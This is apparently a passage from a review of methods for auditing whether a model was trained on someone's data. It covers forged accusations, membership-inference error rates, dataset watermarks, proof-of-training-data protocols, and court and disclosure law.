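An innocent developer may also face an accuser who fabricates evidence. Shao and colleagues define forgery as constructing a dataset *D*ₐ and auxiliary information *I*ₐ such that

*A*(*D*ₐ, *M*, *I*ₐ) = 1, although the developer never trained *M* on *D*ₐ.

The forger has a small clean dataset for the same task and either the model's weights or query access. They alter the dataset's images as if making adversarial examples. To fool an internal-feature audit, they alter the images so that the model is more confident in the correct label, which makes the images look memorised. To fool an audit that looks for planted errors, they alter the images to push the model towards a wrong label, so that the images seem to carry a working trigger.

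Shao and colleagues tried five ways of computing these alterations against a CIFAR-10 model trained on unmarked data. The table applies the benchmark's cut-offs.

| Audit | Result before forgery | Successful forgeries with the weights | Successful forgeries with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Score 0.54, a false alarm | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rapid | Score 0.22 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
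| Dataset inference | *p* = 0.01, a false alarm | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Data-use auditing | No detection after all pairs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Backdoor mark with a target label | *p* = 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Untargeted mark | *p* = 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ZeroMark | *p* = 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Domain watermark | Success rate 12% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Membership inference and dataset inference both flagged the innocent developer before any forgery. When the forger could only query the model, the membership score stayed between 0.53 and 0.55, so the five apparent successes result from the audit's cut-off, not the forgery. Under one of the five forgery methods, dataset inference no longer flagged the developer, because the p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.97 when the forger had the model's weights and to 0.88 when the forger did not.

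Data-use auditing was the easiest to forge. With the model's full outputs, it reached a false verdict after checking 0.13% to 0.41% of the image pairs, but needed 17% to detect real use. If the forger's dataset was the full 7,500 images set aside for attacks, 0.13% is about ten pairs. The audit's guarantee assumes that the owner chooses which version of each image to publish by tossing a fair coin. A forger skips the toss and claims to have published whichever version scores higher under the model. Evidence this strong might make an arbitrator suspicious, but a careful forger could use weaker alterations.

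The results for planted marks are less clear when the forger can only query the model. The forged images received the target label 17% to 35% of the time, yet every p-value was 10⁻¹⁴⁴ or smaller. In the autoencoder experiment, the same audit had a success rate of 16% and a p-value of 1. Shao and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the success rate had to exceed 25%, as the benchmark requires for the domain watermark, only two of the five forgeries of the target-label mark would count as successful.

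ZeroMark resisted nine of ten forgeries. When the forger had the model's weights, forged images received the claimed label up to 98% of the time, but the direction in which the model's answer changed fastest did not usually match the claimed trigger. Shao and colleagues conclude that more complex audits are harder to forge, and suggest using cryptography or marks that carry several bits. However, ZeroMark was one of the easiest audits to evade by changing the training, while data-use auditing was among the hardest. An audit therefore needs to resist both forgery and evasion, which are separate properties.

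Ordinary control experiments do not test for forgery. *Domain Watermark* reports no false accusations in its own tests, with p-values of 1 for the innocent cases on CIFAR-10. Those tests assume the owner made the mark honestly, before seeing the suspect model.

An owner could support that assumption by depositing the marked data and the secret pattern with a neutral party before release. This would prevent the owner from tailoring the pattern to a model that did not yet exist. It would not rule out a pattern that misleads most models, so the arbitrator should also test the pattern on models known not to have been trained on the data. For data-use auditing, the neutral party could receive both versions of every image and toss the coins itself.

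### Why membership scores lack a known error rate

Even an honest owner may be unable to say how often a membership test makes false accusations. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this makes such tests unsound as proof against large commercial models. To define the error rate, they imagine that the developer collected the owner's data *x*, then tossed a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is

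Pr[the test flags *x* | the developer trained without *x*].

To measure this, the owner would have to train the model many times without *x* and count how often the test flagged it. The owner does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and retraining a large model is too expensive anyway.

Auditors often check a test for false positives on texts other than the one in dispute, such as articles published after the model's training data was collected. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose a model trained without *x* has a loss of 0 on it in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other text left out of training is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag *x* half the time, but an auditor who checked it on the other texts would find no false positives.

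Newer articles also differ from older ones because they mention later events, so a model may predict the older articles better without having trained on them. Meeus and colleagues reduced this difference by comparing scientific papers from the month before a model's cut-off date with papers from the month after. But this method works only for data published close to the cut-off, and the developer may have collected the papers much earlier. In that case, the training set would contain none of the papers that the audit treats as possible training data, even if the developer had used thousands of older ones.

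Another proposal is to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. But a final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and publishing it also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that Harry Potter could have been Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would probably still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan writing about him. Comparing the two versions would then wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

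The example is a problem for audits that try to detect paraphrased use. The less a test depends on exact wording, the harder it is to distinguish a model trained on a disguised copy of a book from one trained on other people's writing about the book.

### Random choices made before release

Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the owner to add something random and meaningless to the data. A news publisher could, for example, give each article a random nine-digit number. At the audit, the owner ranks all the possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. If 𝒳 is the set of possible numbers and the test flags a model when the real number is among the top *k*, then

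false positive rate ≤ *k* / |𝒳|.

The owner picked the real number at random, and only *k* numbers can be in the top *k*, so the real one is unlikely to rank near the top by chance, however an innocent model ranks them. With a billion possible numbers, flagging a model only when the real number is among its ten million most probable gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The owner does not need to know anything about the training. If there are too many numbers to check, the owner can estimate the real number's rank from a random sample.

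The number must not influence anything else the developer might train on, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a random-looking string that only a web crawler is likely to read, such as one hidden in a page's code. This kind of string is very easy to remove. A developer who keeps only the visible text, or who has a language model reword each article, will probably discard it without trying to evade an audit.

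They accept two other kinds of evidence: a watermark with a random key, and getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. Plaintiffs in copyright cases typically present such passages, which are persuasive because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 unusual tokens in the right order by chance. But models sometimes complete passages whose exact text was filtered out of their training data, and if a developer rewrote the passage before training, the model may be unable to reproduce the original.

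*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, from May 2026, uses a random key in a less conspicuous way. The owner randomly selects 250 pairs of fairly common words from the dataset as the secret key. A language model then edits the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. In one benchmark question about protecting natural habitats, for example, the edits added "people" and "planet". The changes are small, and in tests on one set of science questions they shifted models' accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

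To audit a model, the owner asks it to write 20,000 questions and measures how often each possible pair of words appears together. The owner then counts how many pairs exceed a threshold, both in the key and among all the candidates. If *N* is the number of candidate pairs, *K* the number that exceed the threshold, *d* the size of the key and *X* the number of key pairs that exceed it, the p-value is

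*p* = Pr[*Z* ≥ *X*],

where *Z* is the number of pairs above the threshold in a random selection of *d* pairs. For example, if 2% of all pairs exceed the threshold, about 5 of the 250 key pairs should do so by chance. If 15 do, the p-value is about 1 in 5,000.

The researchers prove that, at a threshold of *α*, this test flags an innocent model with probability at most *α*. The proof holds for any model and training method because it relies only on the randomness of the owner's choice of key. When they tried 1,000 random keys on each of two unmarked models, the false positive rate generally stayed at or below *α*.

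STAMP, the older method that compares a released version of each question with secret ones, did worse in the same kind of check, with a false positive rate of 15.8% on one benchmark at a threshold of 5%. Its t-test assumes that the released and secret versions are equally predictable, on average, to a model trained on neither. But the keys used to reword the questions can make the whole released set slightly more predictable, and testing more questions doesn't remove this shared bias. In data-use auditing, by contrast, the owner tosses a separate coin for each image.

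The new mark also weakens when the developer mixes the marked text with other data. All four models tested still showed the mark when marked text made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, with median p-values below 0.05. At 0.7%, only the two larger models did, and one of those had a p-value of 0.048. The researchers did not test the mark in pretraining.

The proof covers only false positives. The researchers say they do not aim to withstand a developer who deliberately transforms the dataset, and there is no proven limit on how often such a developer would escape detection. The proof also assumes that the owner chose the key independently of the model's output. A dishonest owner could query the model first, pick 250 pairs that happen to exceed the threshold and claim they are the key, so this method, too, requires the owner to deposit the key in advance.

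### Marks tied to useful content

Shao and colleagues recommend making a mark harder to remove by tying it to content that the developer wants to keep. However, a mark that resembles useful content may also affect models that never trained on it.

X-Mark has this problem because of how its marks are made. Kulkarni and colleagues train the network that makes the mark by rewarding it for causing an unmarked classifier to give the wrong answer. The altered X-rays are therefore adversarial examples, much like the forged images in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The mark had a high success rate even when the owner marked only 0.01% of the images, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of unmarked models.

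This makes the mark's apparent resistance to removal hard to interpret. Its success rate stayed at 100% no matter how many of the final layer's features the researchers pruned, and fine-tuning barely changed it. But if the alteration also misleads models that never learned the mark, a high success rate after pruning does not show that the learned link survived. The fine-tuning test was also mild, because it updated only the final layers.

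Kulkarni and colleagues report that X-Mark lowers the probability of false positives by 12% compared with an earlier mark. The figure seems to come from the rise in the target label's probability in an innocent model, which was 0.29 with the earlier mark and 0.26 with X-Mark. This unwanted effect is smaller with X-Mark, but it is not a false positive rate, which they would have to measure on many innocent models. They suggest using alterations less like natural X-ray features, which should reduce false alarms but could make the mark easier for a developer to filter out.

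*RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ties a mark to the overall pattern of a dataset instead of to individual records. It is designed for tables of synthetic data, which hospitals and banks might share in place of real records. The mark is meant to survive when someone trains a new generator on the marked table and publishes only that generator's output, much as a developer might use synthetic images to evade an audit.

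The owner picks two secret directions in the space of numerical columns and uses them to give each row two coordinates. While generating the table, the owner slightly adjusts the rows so that one coordinate follows a sine wave as the other increases. To check for this mark, the owner groups rows with similar values of one coordinate, averages the other within each group, and measures the strength of the wave at a secret frequency. A generator that accurately copies the relationships between columns should also copy the wave.

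Che and colleagues support this argument with a bound. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the strengths of the wave in the original and regenerated tables, then

Pr[|*L*₁ − *L*₂| ≥ *h*] ≤ 4*e*^(−*ℓh*²/*C*₁) + *C*₂*W*/*h*.

Here *h* is a chosen difference, *ℓ* is the number of averaged points, *W* is the distance between the distributions of those points, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the shape of the wave. The mark is likely to survive when *W* is small and *ℓ* is large.

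The bound is too loose to be much use for datasets of ordinary size. For a pure sine wave, *C*₁ is 10,368. If strength is measured on the usual scale of 0 to 1, with 10,000 points and a difference of 0.5, the first term alone is about 3.1, and an upper limit above 1 on a probability gives the owner no information. One of the two datasets in the experiments had fewer than 15,000 training rows. The bound also concerns distance, not usefulness, so it does not prove that removing the mark always makes the table less useful.

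The experiments give better evidence. The researchers trained four generators on marked tables and then tested whether the mark remained in their output. The figures cover both datasets.

| New generator | AUC for RaMark | Highest AUC among seven older marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two diffusion models | 0.98–1.00 | 0.60 |
| Generative adversarial network | 0.80–0.82 | 0.57 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.57 |

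The last two generators produced much less useful tables. On house-price data, models trained on their output explained 47% to 48% of the variation in prices, compared with 61% for models trained on the marked table. The mark weakened along with the usefulness of the data, as Che and colleagues predicted.

An AUC of 0.79 is still too low to support an accusation on its own. A company that checks tables for many owners must also account for how many keys it tries. Che and colleagues simulated 100,000 owners. If each owner's key had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, checking a table against all 100,000 keys would produce at least one false match about 10% of the time. RaMark examines a published table, not a trained model. To use it in a provenance audit, the owner would need output from the developer's generator, which a classifier trained on the table doesn't provide.

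Shao and colleagues call for audits with certified robustness. A certificate would guarantee detection as long as the developer's changes stayed within stated limits, such as a maximum change to each pixel. None of these three designs provides one. X-Mark's resistance has been shown only in experiments, RaMark's bound does not certify detection at the sizes tested, and the proof for the text mark only protects innocent developers from false accusations.

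### Verifying the training itself

An auditor could avoid many of these problems by examining how the developer trained the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces Proof-of-Training-Data, any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model's weights.

The idea builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, explains how it works. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights *W*ᵢ, a list *I*ᵢ of the examples used, and other information *A*ᵢ needed to resume training. The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, trains on the listed examples, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved set. Repeating every step would mean retraining the whole model,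 so a practical check can cover only some steps.

A false record could pass such a check if the verifier is too lenient. The verifier has to allow small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. A developer might exploit this tolerance by finding permitted examples that change the weights in almost the same way as the protected ones, then listing those instead. The developer might also train secretly on the protected data first and begin the record afterwards. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* raises the similar possibility that a developer trains on privately scraped data before using the trust's data.

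Choi and colleagues add two defences. First, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, so they cannot pick convenient ones later. Second, the verifier can check whether the weights saved soon after a stretch of training fit the examples recorded for that stretch unusually well, as they should, because models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. The researchers report that their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

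These protocols work best when a developer wants to prove what they did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply when the developer does not know all the training data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Proving that a developer left out a particular licensed dataset also remains an open problem. Developers may also have commercial reasons not to share a training record, because it includes the model's weights.

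A completely accurate training record could still hide the use of protected data. In the distillation attack by Zhu and colleagues, the student model trains only on unrelated photographs, so its record would list only those. The owner's data would appear only in the record of the teacher model that labelled the photographs. A record might also list paraphrases or synthetic images without showing what they came from. To rule out these evasions, a verifier would need records for every model that produced training data, as well as for the final model.

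Developers may also want records for their own defence. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a developer facing a membership claim about a model trained on private data. The developer could use a trustworthy record to answer the claim without publishing the data, but a guilty developer could do the same with a forged record.

### A judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer

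*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* sets out what technical evidence would have to achieve in a hostile dispute. In its scenario, a prosecutor presents a text and accuses a developer of training a model on it. The prosecutor can query the model and usually supports the claim with a membership test. The developer may have paraphrased or summarised the text before training. The judge has to decide without seeing the training data.

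The judge also has to choose a threshold *τ* and accept the claim if the test's score exceeds it. Ertan and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the model, the type of text and how predictable that text is. A threshold chosen for news articles could therefore produce many false accusations when applied to poetry.

They treat resistance to rewriting as a minimum requirement for reliable evidence, and cite a 1993 United States Supreme Court opinion on when courts should admit expert evidence. If *A*(*x*) is the test's score for a text *x* and *T*(*x*) is any version with the same meaning, they require

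|*A*(*x*) − *A*(*T*(*x*))| < *ε*

for some small *ε*. If the developer trained on a paraphrase, the original must score almost as highly as the paraphrase itself. The tests they ran on fine-tuned language models did not meet this standard, so they conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own to prove copyright infringement.

The requirement protects owners from evasion but does not protect developers from false accusations. A test could meet it by giving the same high score to every text with a given meaning. Such a test could not distinguish a developer who trained on a disguised medical textbook from one who trained on other books containing the same facts. The difference also matters legally, because copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, not the ideas themselves. A useful standard would also need a limit on false positives, measured on models trained on independent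 material about the same subject.

The protocol also assumes that the judge never sees the training data. Ertan and colleagues argue that intellectual property, privacy and contracts may keep it secret even during a lawsuit. However, courts can order companies to hand over documents, and a judge can restrict who reads them. An audit might then only have to justify a request for the training records, which requires weaker evidence than proving infringement.

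### Court documents and disclosure duties

Ertan and colleagues' own example shows how much documents can reveal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case they describe, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. By their account, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model, and held that the training did not violate copyright law.

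Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order found that training on the books was fair use, but it did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A provenance audit could not have resolved the piracy question, because a model behaves the same whether it was trained on a pirated or a purchased copy of a book.

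Documents can also expose evasion that leaves no trace in the model. Download logs might show when a developer obtained a dataset, and the code that prepared the data might contain a paraphrasing step or a filter for removing marks. Saved copies of a teacher model would let an auditor test the teacher instead of its student. However, this evidence is available only if the developer kept the files, and an owner may need to sue to see them.

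Disclosure laws can provide some information earlier. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. California's AB 2013, passed the same year, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training datasets, starting in January 2026. The description must cover where the datasets came from, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Shao and colleagues also point to the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to be informed about the use of their data.

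These duties are too general to replace an audit. A summary may name broad sources, such as public websites, without listing every dataset, so a dataset missing from the summary may still have been used. Both laws focus on general-purpose or generative models, while most of the audits and evasions above concern image classifiers. Disclosure is most useful when it covers steps a developer could use to evade an audit. For instance, the California law requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, which could prompt a data owner to ask what data the generator was trained on.
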